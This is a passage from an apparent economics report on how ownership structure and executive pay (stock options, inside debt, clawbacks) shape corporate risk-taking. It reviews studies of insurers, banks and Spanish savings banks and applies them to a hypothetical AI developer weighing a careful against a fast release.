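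If shareholders first put in $40,000, the stock insurer can pay every claim in full, and its customers receive $100,000 on average. The shareholders get back either $80,000 or nothing, so they break even on average. (These figures are invented.) Investors with many other holdings can absorb a bad year more easily than a mutual's members can, which gives stock companies an advantage in types of insurance where total claims vary widely.

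### Risk across lines of insurance

Lamm-Tennant and Starks (1993), in *Stock versus Mutual Ownership Structures*, compared insurers' risk using their loss ratios, which are claims divided by premiums. For each insurer, they calculated the variance of the annual ratio from 1980 to 1987, a measure of how widely it swung from year to year. Stock insurers had higher variance than mutual insurers and wrote relatively more business in riskier lines of insurance and riskier states.

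Both explanations predict this result. Shareholders who gain from large swings might push their company into risky lines, but stock companies might equally enter those lines because the work requires managers with more discretion or investors with more capital. The measure is also an incomplete guide to failure because it leaves out an insurer's investments and the capital it holds against losses.

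Figures from Born and colleagues suggest that the mix of business may not be the whole explanation. Insurance against damage to private cars is among the most routine lines, yet in every year from 1984 to 1991, loss ratios in that line varied more from company to company among stock insurers than among mutuals. But a few badly run stock insurers could produce that variation as easily as a general taste for risk.

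### What insurers did after a bad year

Born and colleagues compared insurers selling the same line of insurance in the same state, which removes much of the difference in their business. They used records from almost every US insurer and covered eight lines, including home, car, medical malpractice and general liability. They looked at how an insurer's premiums changed after a year in which its loss ratio was high for that line and state.

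Stock insurers cut back more than mutuals in all eight lines. The estimates imply that a loss ratio twice the state's average lowered a stock insurer's premiums the next year by 2% to 6% relative to a mutual's, depending on the line. The effect is modest, but several bad years in a row would add up to more because most of one year's business carries over into the next.

Some stock insurers were owned by mutuals, and in 1991 these companies collected almost a third of all US property and casualty premiums. Their extra response to a bad year was typically about half that of other stock insurers, so, like the thrift hybrids, they fell between the mutual and stock forms.

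This pattern varies between insurance markets. In general liability, losses rose sharply in the mid-1980s after US courts had made it easier to win damages. Stock insurers' share of premiums fell from 87% in 1984 to 52% in 1991, and mutuals' share fell proportionally more, from 11% to 5%. In medical malpractice, stock insurers' share fell from 58% to 40% while mutuals' stayed at 17%. Much of the business went to groups of buyers who had pooled their own risks.

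These results are good evidence that the two forms behave differently, but they don't show that stock insurers are more reckless. Pulling out of a losing market leaves customers without cover but may protect the company's capital, and an insurer that remains in the market out of loyalty may be taking the larger risk. Born and colleagues also could not separate the influence of shareholders from that of stock companies' easier access to capital.

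### When states guaranteed insurers' promises

A better test needs a change that the firms did not choose. US states provided one between 1969 and 1982, when they passed laws creating guaranty funds. A guaranty fund pays customers' claims if their insurer fails, usually by charging the surviving insurers afterwards. Like deposit insurance, this guarantee makes customers less vigilant. Insurers that take more risk do not pay more for it.

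Mayers, Lee and Smith (1996), in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, found that insurers' investments became riskier after these guaranty-fund laws passed, but the increase was statistically significant only for stock insurers. This is the pattern we would expect from risk-shifting.

Selection does not easily explain the result. Insurers had normally settled on an ownership form long before their state passed a guaranty fund law, and the law did not change who ran them or what they insured. If stock insurers held risky investments only because those suited their business, they had no reason to add more when the law passed.

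The states also adopted guaranty-fund laws at different times, so a rival explanation for the result would have to appear in one state after another, each time just as the law changed. Federal deposit insurance, by contrast, began across the whole country at once, so anything else that happened in the same years might explain a change in how banks behaved. The guaranty-fund result also complements the thrift evidence from 1989, when stock thrifts pulled back from risk after the government stopped rescuing their shareholders.

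There are still two reasons for caution. States may have passed the laws in response to insurers' failures, at times when other conditions were changing too. And finding a significant increase only at stock insurers does not establish that they responded more than mutuals did, because the estimate for mutuals may have been less precise.

Insurers can also exploit a guarantee by selling more policies. An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, so rapid growth is rather like borrowing. In Bohn and Hall's *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* (1997), more than a third of failed property and casualty insurers had increased their total premiums by over 50% in the two years before failing. The growth was more pronounced in lines of insurance where claims take years to arrive. Insurers showed fewer signs of exploiting the guarantee where regulators had more resources.

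Conversions are weaker evidence than guaranty funds because companies decide when to convert. Mayers and Smith (2002), in *Ownership Structure and Control*, found that insurers that became stock companies had little capital and fast-growing premiums in the years before they converted. Such a company might well have taken more risk even if it had stayed a mutual. The same doubt applies to the thrift conversions of the 1980s.

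Earlier differences in risk seem to matter less for some other changes of owner. *Falling under the control of a different type of owner* examined commercial banks in 17 European countries whose owners changed, for example from a family to an institutional investor. Before the change, these banks were neither riskier nor safer than others, but their risk changed significantly afterwards.

### Cooperative and state-owned banks in Europe

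In Europe, national law often determined what form a bank could take. *Does ownership affect bank profitability?* (Fernández, Fonseca and González) points out that this weakens the selection problem, because these banks could not choose the form that suited their risks. Some of the problem remains, since a cooperative bank may still serve different customers from a national commercial bank.

*Ownership Structure, Risk and Performance in the European Banking Industry* (Iannotta, Nocera and Sironi, 2006) compared 181 large banks in 15 countries between 1999 and 2004. It controlled for size, capital, funding, country and year, and measured the quality of a bank's loans by how much the bank set aside for bad ones. Mutual banks set aside less than privately owned stock banks, and government-owned banks set aside more. Among banks with listed shares, mutuals also had less volatile assets, but they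 were not significantly further from insolvency.

There is some evidence here that mutuals are more cautious, but it is not robust. The difference in loan quality was no longer statistically significant when Iannotta and colleagues narrowed the sample to banks with data on their largest shareholder. They also left out banks that entered, closed or changed hands during the six years, although they report similar results with all banks included.

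A later study, *Organizational Structure and Performance in European Banks* (2015), used data up to 2011 to compare shareholder banks with stakeholder banks, a broader group that includes cooperatives and savings banks. Before the financial crisis, the shareholder banks were more profitable and the stakeholder banks had better loans.

One difficulty is classifying the banks. Iannotta and colleagues counted Spain's savings banks as mutuals because votes in them did not depend on how many shares a person held. Fernández and colleagues counted the same banks as state-owned because local and regional governments were the most powerful group in them. Events after 2008 made this difference important.

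### Spain's savings banks

The Spanish savings banks, or *cajas de ahorros*, were foundations with no shareholders. They put their profits into reserves and social and cultural projects. Representatives of depositors, employees, founders and local and regional governments sat on their governing bodies. Fernández and colleagues report that governments had majority control of half of the cajas, and that the cajas held 43% of all Spanish bank deposits in the 1990s.

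In theory, the cajas (Spanish savings banks) should have been cautious. Fernández and colleagues argue that the usual reasons for mutuals' caution, such as having no separate shareholders and finding it hard to replace lost capital, apply equally to state-owned savings banks.

Early evidence seemed to support this. Fernández and colleagues used data from eight countries for 1990 to 1997 and attributed state-owned banks' higher risk-adjusted profits to lower risk-taking.

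The cajas then lent heavily to builders and property developers during Spain's housing boom. When the boom ended in 2008, many of these loans went bad, and the authorities had to rescue or merge many of the cajas. Seven combined their banking businesses to form Bankia, which the government took over in 2012. Spain borrowed about €41bn from its European partners in 2012 and 2013 to repair its banks.

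Research from the boom years could easily have missed this danger. While prices are rising, a property developer whose project is in trouble can often sell it or borrow more, so a bank may report few bad loans until the market turns. US thrifts' construction loans also looked harmless in 2006. Iannotta and colleagues found that mutual banks had better loans, but their data end in 2004 and include cajas that had not yet faced the crash.

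The cajas' record rules out the claim that having no shareholders is enough to make a bank cautious. It does not show that foundations are always reckless. La Caixa in Barcelona, one of the largest cajas, came through the crisis without a state takeover, while Banco Popular, a stock bank, failed in 2017 largely because of old property loans.

Political control is a more promising explanation. Fernández and colleagues saw that it could either lower or raise risk. Politicians who find a bank useful may limit its risks to avoid losing it, or they may press it to finance popular projects that would not otherwise get a loan. In a housing boom, lending to builders immediately brings jobs and visible new development to a region, while the losses may come years later, when someone else is in office. Depositors also had seats on the governing bodies, but deposit insurance gave most of them little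 reason to object.

### British building societies

Building societies are British mutuals that take savings and lend mainly for homes. A 1986 law allowed them to become stock companies. Abbey National did so in 1989, and several others, including Halifax and Northern Rock, followed in 1997. By early 2009 none of the converted societies was still independent. Some had been bought because they were attractive businesses, but the government nationalised Northern Rock in 2008 and took over Bradford & Bingley's mortgage business later that year. Nationwide, the largest society to stay mutual, survived.

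Iannotta and colleagues also cite a 1999 study by Tomas Valnek, which found that building societies set aside less for bad loans than British stock banks did. But conversion changed the rules as well as the owners, which weakens what at first looks like the strongest case for mutual ownership. By law, a building society had to raise at least half its funds from its members. After Northern Rock converted, it was free of that limit and came to rely mostly on borrowing from financial markets, which it could not legally have done as a mutual, however ambitious its managers. Those markets stopped lending to it in 2007.

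Mutuals could also fail within those rules. Dunfermline Building Society, which had never converted, collapsed in 2009 after making large commercial property loans. The British record is therefore evidence for combining mutual ownership with legal limits on funding and lending, but it shows little about how well either would have worked alone.

### Who holds control

In most mutual thrifts and insurers, which have no shareholders, the managers decide how much risk to take. Their jobs may be less secure than critics of mutuals assume. *On the Choice of Organizational Form* cites research by James Bohn on 261 US insurers between 1984 and 1992, in which 8.3% of mutuals' chief executives left in an average year, compared with 6% at stock insurers. Chief executives at both types of insurer were more likely to leave when results were poor.

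This supports Schrand and Unal's view that mutual thrifts were cautious because of what their managers stood to lose. The same reasoning helps explain why the cajas were different, since the politicians who controlled many of them could benefit from a local building boom and had little of their own money at stake.

Shareholders' circumstances matter in a similar way. Iannotta and colleagues found that the larger the biggest shareholder's stake, the better the bank's loans and the lower its risk of insolvency. They had expected banks with one dominant shareholder to take more risk, because such an owner can overrule cautious managers. One possible reason for the finding is that these owners, like many chief executives, have much of their wealth in one company.

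## How leaders' pay affects the risks a company takes

A leader with most of their wealth in one company has good reason to be careful with it, but how careful depends on whether they hold shares or options. Shares lose value whenever the company does, whereas an option to buy shares at a set price pays nothing if the share price ends up anywhere below that price. Two leaders with equally valuable holdings may therefore want to take very different risks.

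### Delta and vega

Researchers sum up a leader's holdings in two numbers. Pay-performance sensitivity, or delta, is how much the leader's wealth changes when the company's value changes by a given amount. Vega is how much it changes when the share price becomes more volatile. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, use the standard units: a 1% rise in the share price for delta, and a rise of 0.01 in volatility for vega. If W is the leader's wealth in the company, P the share price and σ its volatility, then

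delta = 0.01 × P × ∂W/∂P

vega = 0.01 × ∂W/∂σ

where ∂W/∂P is the change in W for each dollar's change in P, with everything else held fixed. For a leader with n shares, and m options that have T years to run, the standard option-pricing formula gives (ignoring dividends)

delta = 0.01 × P × [n + m × N(d₁)]

vega = 0.01 × m × P × √T × φ(d₁)

d₁ = [ln(P/X) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

X is the price at which the leader may buy shares, and r is the interest rate. N(d₁) lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the share price is far above X, so the option then behaves almost like a share. φ(d₁) is the height of the bell curve at d₁, and is small when the share price is far from X in either direction, because a little more volatility then hardly affects whether the option will pay off.

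Suppose a developer's shares are worth $60bn and its leader owns 1% of them. The delta is $6m, and the vega is zero by convention. If the leader instead had ten-year options to buy 1% of the company at today's price, with annual volatility of 50% and an interest rate of 4%, the delta would be about $5.1m and the vega about $4.4m. The leader's wealth would then depend on both the share price and its volatility, which is why the effect of such options on behaviour is hard to predict.

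Jensen and Murphy (1990) made the best-known early estimate of pay-performance sensitivity in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*. Counting pay, options, shares and the chance of dismissal, they found that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. Shares provided much more of this incentive than pay or the threat of dismissal, even though most chief executives owned only a tiny fraction of their company's stock.

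In a large company, even a third of one percent of the share value is a lot of money and could affect a leader's decisions. At Jensen and Murphy's rate, a 1% rise in the developer's $60bn share value would add $1.95m to its leader's wealth, and an accident that wiped out the shares would cost the leader $195m.

### Why options can make a leader bolder, or more cautious

The developer in the earlier example owes $60bn. Its shareholders would get $60bn for certain under the careful plan, and an even chance of $130bn or nothing under the fast one. Suppose the leader has $10m of other wealth and logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their wealth would please them as much as halving it would hurt. To such a person, an even chance of two levels of wealth is worth the same as having the square root of their product for certain. The table shows the leader's total wealth under four kinds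 of pay.

| Leader's pay ($m) | Careful plan | Fast plan, success | Fast plan, accident | Certain sum worth as much as the fast plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the shares | 610 | 1,310 | 10 | 114 |
| Options on 1%, at a $60bn valuation | 10 | 710 | 10 | 84 |
| Options on 1%, at a $20bn valuation | 410 | 1,110 | 10 | 105 |
| 1% of the shares, plus options on 1% at $60bn | 610 | 2,010 | 10 | 142 |

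If the leader is paid only in shares, the careful plan gives them a certain $610m, while the fast plan is a gamble they value at $114m, so they choose the careful plan. If they are paid in options to buy shares at today's $60bn valuation, the careful plan earns them nothing. The fast plan might earn them $700m, and an accident would leave them no worse off than the careful plan would, so they choose the fast plan even though they dislike risk as much as before.

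Options do not always increase a leader's appetite for risk, as the economist Stephen Ross showed in 2004. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, describe two opposing forces. The convexity effect encourages risk-taking because an option's payoff grows with large gains but cannot fall below zero. The magnification effect can discourage it because options also tie more of the leader's wealth to the share price, and a leader who dislikes risk may then want a steadier company.

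In the last two rows of the table, magnification has the larger effect. Options to buy at a $20bn valuation are already worth $400m under the careful plan, so the leader has something to lose and turns the gamble down. In this example, the leader's choice switches at a valuation of about $52bn. A grant that encourages gambling when the board makes it can therefore encourage caution after the share price has risen.

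Shares a leader already owns also affect the choice of plan. A leader with 1% of the company stays cautious even after receiving the $60bn options. Owning about $85m of shares, or 0.14% of the company, would be enough to make a leader with those options switch back to the careful plan.

Wealth outside the company, by contrast, makes a leader more willing to take risks. With 1% of the shares and no options, this leader would prefer the fast plan if their other wealth exceeded $3.6bn, because losing the shares would no longer ruin them. A leader with enough outside wealth views the company's risks almost as a diversified shareholder does.

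Shareholders have reason to want their leader to take more risk than pay in shares alone would encourage. In *How Important are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, Dittmann, Yu and Zhang modelled the best contract for shareholders when a chief executive dislikes risk, and fitted the model to data on 1,707 chief executives. Under that contract, the leader is protected from losses when results are bad. Pay rises at an increasing rate through middling results and at a decreasing rate when results are very good. The model fit actual contracts much better than one that left out risk-taking. But the contract is designed to serve shareholders, and a lender or a bystander would be unlikely to want the leader shielded from bad outcomes.

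### Correlations between pay and risk

Companies whose leaders have a high vega tend to take more risk. In *Managerial incentives and risk-taking*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006) found that these companies spent relatively more on research and development and less on plant and equipment, concentrated on fewer lines of business and borrowed more. The results control for delta and for the effect of a company's risk on its pay policy.

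The main difficulty is that risk could explain pay, since a board may offer options because it wants its chief executive to pursue risky projects. Coles and colleagues also found that riskier policies generally led to pay with a higher vega and a lower delta. To address this, they estimated equations for pay and policy together. Gormley and colleagues object that this method requires strong assumptions, such as that the riskiness of a company's business environment does not affect which projects it chooses.

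### When a chemical turns out to cause cancer

Gormley and colleagues studied sudden increases in risk that neither boards nor leaders had expected. These occurred when the US National Toxicology Program added a chemical to its *Report on Carcinogens*, which exposed companies whose workers had already handled the chemical to possible lawsuits and new regulation. A typical liability of this kind was around 5% of a company's assets, enough to raise the median company's probability of financial distress thirtyfold.

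Gormley and colleagues counted a company as exposed if a government survey had found at least 5% of the workers in its industry in contact with the chemical. This gave 143 exposed companies, in five years between 1985 and 2004, and 341 unexposed companies in similar industries. The two groups had been much alike in size, profitability, volatility and pay. The researchers then asked whether the options and shares that chief executives already held affected their response over the next three years.

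A leader can offset a new risk by borrowing less, holding more cash or buying unrelated businesses. Stock options weaken the incentive to do this, because they are worth less when the share price is steadier. Consistent with this, the variance of share returns rose by about 0.10 at the average exposed company, compared with a sample average of 0.23. It rose by about 0.15 where the chief executive's vega, the sensitivity of their option value to share-price volatility, was one standard deviation higher.

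These chief executives built up less cash and made smaller cuts to research. They were also 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to make an acquisition in an unrelated business. They seemed to reduce borrowing less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adding a full set of controls. A higher delta went with more cash and larger cuts in borrowing, as one would expect if shares make a leader more careful.

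Boards at exposed companies also immediately reduced the delta and vega of new pay, and chief executives there cashed in over $1m more of their options than those at other companies did. This confirms that risk affects pay. But because chief executives still held old grants, the delta of their total holdings was not significantly lower until the fourth year, and the vega not until the sixth. A board that discovers a new danger can therefore change next year's pay quickly, but its leader will keep responding to grants made before the danger was known.

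The main doubt about the study is that leaders who don't mind risk may end up at companies that pay in options, and would respond less to danger however they were paid. Gormley and colleagues could not rule this out, though their results held up after they controlled for the chief executive's age and tenure and the company's size, debt and bankruptcy risk.

Of the main studies of pay and financial risk, this one examines the situation most like that of an AI developer that learns its product is more dangerous than it thought. But its measures are all financial. A company could hold more cash against future lawsuits without doing more to protect its workers, so the study does not show whether stock options affect how carefully a company protects other people's safety.

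### Option grants that rose on a schedule

Gormley and colleagues studied a change in risk, with pay arrangements already in place. Shue and Townsend studied changes in pay itself, using data on chief executives of large and mid-sized US companies from 1992 to 2010. Many boards set option grants for two or more years at a time, which led to increases whose timing had little to do with the company's circumstances.

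Some boards used a fixed-value plan, which gave the chief executive options worth the same amount each year until the plan ended. Because pay generally rises over time, the next plan usually started with a noticeably larger grant. Boards sometimes renegotiated early, perhaps because the company's prospects had changed, so Shue and Townsend used the years when a new plan was due, based on the length of the previous one. In those years the value of new grants rose by about 15% more than in other years. Different companies were due for new plans in different years, so general market conditions could not easily explain what followed.

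Other boards used a fixed-number plan. Suppose a chief executive receives 28,128 options worth $1m, and the share price then rises by 20%. Under this plan, the next grant is another 28,128 options, now worth $1.2m. A chief executive on a fixed-value plan would get fewer options, still worth $1m. An industry boom therefore raises the value of new grants only under fixed-number plans. Shue and Townsend compared how companies with each type of plan responded to their industries' returns. The comparison is valid only if the two groups had no other reason to respond differently.

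Both methods gave similar estimates. A 10% larger grant raised the volatility of a company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. In one estimate, a typical company's volatility would rise from 29% a year to about 30.1%. The effect was larger when the new grant was large compared with the options the chief executive already held.

This is the best evidence that options increase risk on balance, because the two methods depend on different assumptions and both measure the combined effect of convexity and magnification. But most of the extra volatility came from borrowing, which makes share prices swing more widely even if the company's business stays the same. Grants had a modest and generally not statistically significant effect on investment.

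The borrowing result may be a poor guide for technology companies. Shue and Townsend found what they call suggestive evidence that options had a stronger effect in finance and high technology, where executives may have more ways to change risk besides borrowing. The evidence doesn't show which decisions changed.

### The 2005 accounting rule

Until 2005, most US companies could give their leaders options without reporting any cost. They valued each option at the gap between the share price and the price at which the leader could buy, which was usually zero on the day of the grant. A new accounting standard, FAS 123R, then required them to report what the options were worth as a cost. The rule made options look more expensive without changing the business itself, so researchers could use it to study what happens when companies cut leaders' options.

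Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, found that options' share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points. The companies that faced the largest new accounting charges cut options most. Boards replaced the options with bonuses, restricted shares and long-term awards, so vega fell significantly while delta changed little. Risk should have fallen too if options had been driving it, but they found little sign of lower risk in companies' investment, financing or share volatility.

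They concluded that companies had not granted options mainly to encourage risk, and that favourable accounting had been an important reason. The cuts in options bore little relation to how much a company stood to gain from bolder leadership, which supports this view.

Other researchers have questioned the test. Gormley and colleagues point out that companies had debated the rule for years, and that over a hundred had started reporting the cost of options by 2002. Shue and Townsend add that the rule applied to every company at once, which makes it hard to know what would have happened without it. Much of the pay that replaced options was also more like options than it looked. By 2008, nearly 40% of share awards depended on meeting a performance target. An award that pays nothing below the target and more above it rewards risk-taking much as an option does.

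Two later studies of the same rule did find an effect. Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2016), in *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management*, examined how oil and gas companies hedged against risk. Companies that had paid their chief executives in options hedged far more after the rule, compared with similar companies that had not used options or had already been reporting their cost.

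In *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang compared companies whose option costs were above average before the rule with other companies. They argued that share volatility is a poor measure of a leader's choices, because much of it comes from the market. Instead, they estimated the risk of each company's mix of businesses from the share returns of companies that operated in only one of those businesses. By this measure, risk fell by about 8% at the companies the rule affected most. These companies spent as much as before on research, equipment and acquisitions, but closed riskier lines of business and opened safer ones with poorer prospects.

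This may explain why Hayes and colleagues saw so little change in spending or volatility. But the measure is limited too, because it records only moves between industries. It would show no change if a company stayed in one business and cut its testing in half.

The wider literature is also divided. Carline and colleagues cite Christopher Armstrong and Rahul Vashishtha, who found that vega encouraged chief executives to take more market-wide risk but not more company-specific risk. Leaders can offset market-wide risk in their personal portfolios, but it is much harder for them to insure against an accident at the company. If that finding holds generally, options may encourage dangerous product launches less than their effect on share volatility would suggest. But Carline and colleagues found that both kinds of risk fell after the rule.

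Job security seems to matter alongside pay. According to Hayes and colleagues, Angie Low studied a court ruling that reduced the threat of takeovers and found that companies became less volatile afterwards if their leaders' pay had little convexity, meaning it gave them little reward for volatility in the share price. Boards then appeared to increase the convexity. Leaders who are protected from takeovers and have little convexity in their pay are in a similar position to managers at mutual thrifts.

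### Did pay cause the banks' losses in 2008?

After the 2008 financial crisis, many politicians and economists blamed bonuses and options for encouraging banks to take too much risk. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested this by comparing the 2006 pay of chief executives at 95 US banks with how those banks then performed.

The median bank chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times their total pay for 2006. Large holdings did not protect banks. At banks where the value of the chief executive's holdings was one standard deviation more sensitive to the share price, the share return in 2007 and 2008 was 9.6 percentage points lower, and the return on equity in 2008 was 10.5 points lower.

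On this evidence, options were not to blame. Banks did no worse if their chief executives had a higher vega, meaning their options gained more from share-price volatility, or if they paid larger cash bonuses. Chief executives did not sell their shares as the crisis approached, and they lost a great deal of money. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that these leaders had probably taken risks they wrongly believed were good for shareholders.

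In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) objected to judging leaders' incentives only by what they lost when their companies collapsed. They added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers, both failed investment banks, received from 2000 to 2008.

| 2000–08, at 2009 prices | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the five executives' holdings in 2000 | about $800m | about $600m |
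| Cash bonuses | over $300m | over $150m |
| Sales of shares and options | about $1.1bn | about $850m |
| Total cash received | about $1.4bn | about $1bn |

The head of each bank lost more than $900m on paper as its shares collapsed. But the five executives at each bank had together already taken out far more than their holdings were worth at the start, and had sold more shares than they still held at the end. Neither bank recovered any of the bonuses. Shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money.

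Selling shares early could change the leader's choice in the developer example. Suppose the leader with 1% of the shares picks the fast plan and can sell two-thirds of that stake at its average value before anyone knows how the plan will turn out. The leader then has $877m after a success and $443m after an accident. They would value that gamble at $623m, slightly more than the $610m they would have under the careful plan, so they would choose the fast plan even though they dislike risk as much as before.

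The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Both conclude that the executives did not foresee the crash, because executives who did would have sold all their shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz take this as evidence that leaders did not knowingly gamble for short-term gain. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that leaders who have already cashed out large sums have less reason to worry about a disaster at some uncertain date, whether or not they expect one. They accept that their study does not prove that pay caused the risk-taking, and it could not do so because it covers two failed banks and no surviving ones for comparison.

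In the broader sample, banks did worse when their chief executives' interests were closely aligned with those of shareholders, which casts more doubt on the hope that large shareholdings will make leaders careful. This may be because, in a company as indebted as a bank, a leader who serves shareholders faithfully may take risks at other people's expense. The chief executives could also simply have shared their shareholders' optimism.

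### Pay that falls when the company fails

A leader who is also one of the company's creditors has a reason to protect creditors. Many US executives have pensions and deferred salary that the company has promised but not safely set aside, so if it goes bankrupt, the executives must wait to be paid along with its other lenders. Economists call such promises inside debt.

In the example, the fast plan raises the average value of the developer's shares by $5bn and lowers that of its debt by $20bn. A leader who owned 1% of the shares and cared only about averages would gain $50m from the fast plan. If the leader also held an unsecured pension claim equal to 0.25% of the debt, or $150m, that claim would lose an average of $50m and cancel the gain. A larger claim would make this leader prefer the careful plan.

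Vega, a common measure of incentives, counts only a manager's options. It leaves out the developer's shares, which also gain from volatility because the company is in debt, and a pension, which loses value from it. *Managerial Incentives to Increase Risk Provided by Debt, Stock, and Options* combined a manager's debt, shares and options in a single measure of how their wealth responds to volatility. This measure explained companies' risk choices better than vega did.

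In 2011 Alex Edmans and Qi Liu explained why a pension claim may work better than a bonus paid for keeping the company solvent. The leader loses the bonus in any bankruptcy, however severe, so once failure looks likely the bonus no longer gives the leader a reason to limit the damage. A pension claim still does, because its value depends on how much is left for creditors. Leaders usually need a larger share of the company's equity than of its debt to make them work hard, so Edmans and Liu did not recommend equal proportions.

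US companies first had to disclose leaders' pensions and deferred pay, known as inside debt, in full in 2007. Chenyang Wei and David Yermack found that when a chief executive turned out to have a lot of it, the company's bonds rose, its shares fell and both became less volatile. Investors evidently expected the company to be more cautious, and they may have expected too much caution, because the bonds and shares together lost value. These price changes reflect only investors' expectations, but Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found that banks whose chief executives held more inside debt relative to shares in 2006 were less likely to default in the crisis that followed. This is a correlation, and it could arise because cautious chief executives prefer pensions.

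Patrick Bolton, Hamid Mehran and Joel Shapiro proposed linking a bank leader's pay to the price of insuring the bank's debt against default. That price rises as soon as investors think the bank has become riskier, so the leader's pay would fall before any failure. The idea works only if investors can see what the company is doing, which is doubtful when the danger comes from an untested AI model. It would also do little where investors expect a government rescue. Bolton and colleagues recognised that shareholders might not want such a contract, since they profit from the risk it discourages.

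Deferral makes leaders wait before they can sell shares or collect a bonus. In the example, a leader who must hold all their shares until the outcome is known chooses the careful plan again. There is good evidence that the timing of sales affects behaviour. Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found that companies increased research and other investment more slowly when many of their chief executive's shares were about to become saleable. Like research, testing an AI model takes money and time now and brings its benefits later. But a delay helps only if it lasts longer than the danger, and nobody knows how long a model's worst effects would take to appear.

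A clawback lets the company reclaim pay. Suppose a leader gets a $40m bonus for releasing a model on time but must return it if there is an accident. If the chance of an accident is 50%, the bonus is still worth $20m on average, compared with nothing for missing the date, so the clawback only halves the incentive to release on time. A pension can discourage risk more, because the leader could lose money that is already theirs.

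Clawbacks can also lead managers to flatter profits in a different way. Lilian Chan and colleagues found that when companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily, mostly to deter false accounts, managers did less to make profits look better through accounting judgements but more through real decisions such as cutting research. Since late 2023 US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' bonuses when the accounts used to calculate them prove wrong. An accident with an AI model would not trigger that rule unless the company had also misstated its results.

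All these arrangements protect lenders first. A leader with a pension ignores the $200bn that the accident costs outsiders unless those outsiders have a claim on the developer. Legal liability gives them one, and so affects the leader's choice even though it did not affect the shareholders' choice. If victims rank equally with lenders, the remaining $20bn must cover $260bn of claims, so lenders receive about $4.6bn instead of $20bn, and the leader's pension shrinks accordingly. A claim on 0.18% of the debt, instead of 0.25%, would then be enough to offset the gain on the leader's shares.

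## From financial risk to harm to other people

The studies of thrifts, insurers and banks measured profit volatility, bad loans and company failures. The main worry about AI developers is that their products will hurt people, and a company's finances are an unreliable measure of that risk.

Financial risk and physical danger go together when one event would cause both. In the $60bn example, the accident that costs outsiders $200bn also destroys most of the company's value, so a manager who avoids it to keep their job also protects strangers. But a company can take more financial risk without endangering anyone outside it. For example, most of the extra volatility that Shue and Townsend traced to option grants came from borrowing. A company can also make its profits look steadier by spending less on safety, so that its financial measures improve as the danger grows.

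Financial losses and AI accidents also differ in who bears the harm. If mutual ownership itself makes a thrift cautious, it does so because the same people would gain or lose from a gamble. But most people an AI accident would hurt own no part of the developer, have lent it no money and may never have used its products.

### When the gamble pays for the whole company

In the original example, the fast plan lowers the company's average value from $120bn to $105bn. Now suppose everything else stays the same, but a rival wins some of the developer's customers while the developer is still testing, so the careful plan leaves the company worth $100bn.

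Someone who held every share and every loan would now choose the fast plan, and so would a mutual that cared only about its members' average return. On average, either would gain $5bn by doing so, while outsiders would lose $100bn. Society as a whole would get $100bn from the careful plan and $5bn from the fast one.

Suppose V₁ is the company's value under the careful plan, V₂ is its average value under the fast plan, p is the chance of an accident and H is the harm an accident would do to outsiders. The company chooses the fast plan if V₂ > V₁, but society is better off with that plan only if V₂ − pH > V₁. Because the company's condition does not include H, it would make the same choice even if the accident cost outsiders $2tn.

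The owners would choose differently if they bore enough of the outside harm themselves. In this version, bearing 5% of it would cancel their $5bn gain. A mutual whose members included more than 5% of the likely victims might therefore take care to protect them, but a developer with a few thousand investors and staff would not.

The financial evidence is most useful for gambles that are bad for the company as a whole. Managers of mutuals on fixed salaries might still refuse a profitable gamble because they could lose their jobs, but only if an accident would threaten the company.

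### Harm that takes decades to reach the accounts

Some harms take a very long time to threaten the company that causes them. From 1951 to 2013, the chemical company DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, into the air, soil and drinking water of nearby communities. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents from lawsuits to reconstruct a decision that executives made in 1984, after learning that PFOA had reached local water supplies. They could have stopped using it or burned off the emissions, but they did neither and doubled production.

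An incinerator would have cost DuPont $1m to build and $1m a year to run, or about $19m in total at 1984 values. The emissions did at least $369m of harm, counting only six diseases among 70,000 people who lived near one plant. DuPont paid more than $1bn in fines and settlements, but it agreed to the largest payment in 2017, 33 years after deciding not to build the incinerator, so the payments were worth about $100m at 1984 values. Executives who cared only about shareholders would have built the incinerator only if they thought the chance of getting caught was above 19%.

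Nobody knows what chance the executives expected, and the 19% figure leaves out any damage to DuPont's reputation. But Shapira and Zingales have good reasons to think that the executives expected a chance below 19%. The law relied largely on chemical companies to report dangers themselves. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, it received 11,000 of them, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. By the time news of the pollution spread, the people in charge in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press.

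This is one case, which Shapira and Zingales chose because DuPont's good reputation made it an unlikely offender. It shows that a company can do great harm for decades with little sign of it in its profits. The harm would not show in the value of a leader's shares either, even if the leader had to hold them for ten years.

### Options, earnings targets and injuries

A few studies measure safety directly. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies where stock options made up a larger share of the chief executive's pay, averaged over two years, were later more likely to recall products and had more recalls. Public Citizen noted that the companies came from two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely. The probability of a recall was 35% higher when options made up 75% of pay rather than 25%, according to a press report quoted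 in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016).

The link was weaker for founders and for chief executives who had been in the job longer, perhaps because they often already own a lot of shares and so have more to lose when a product fails.

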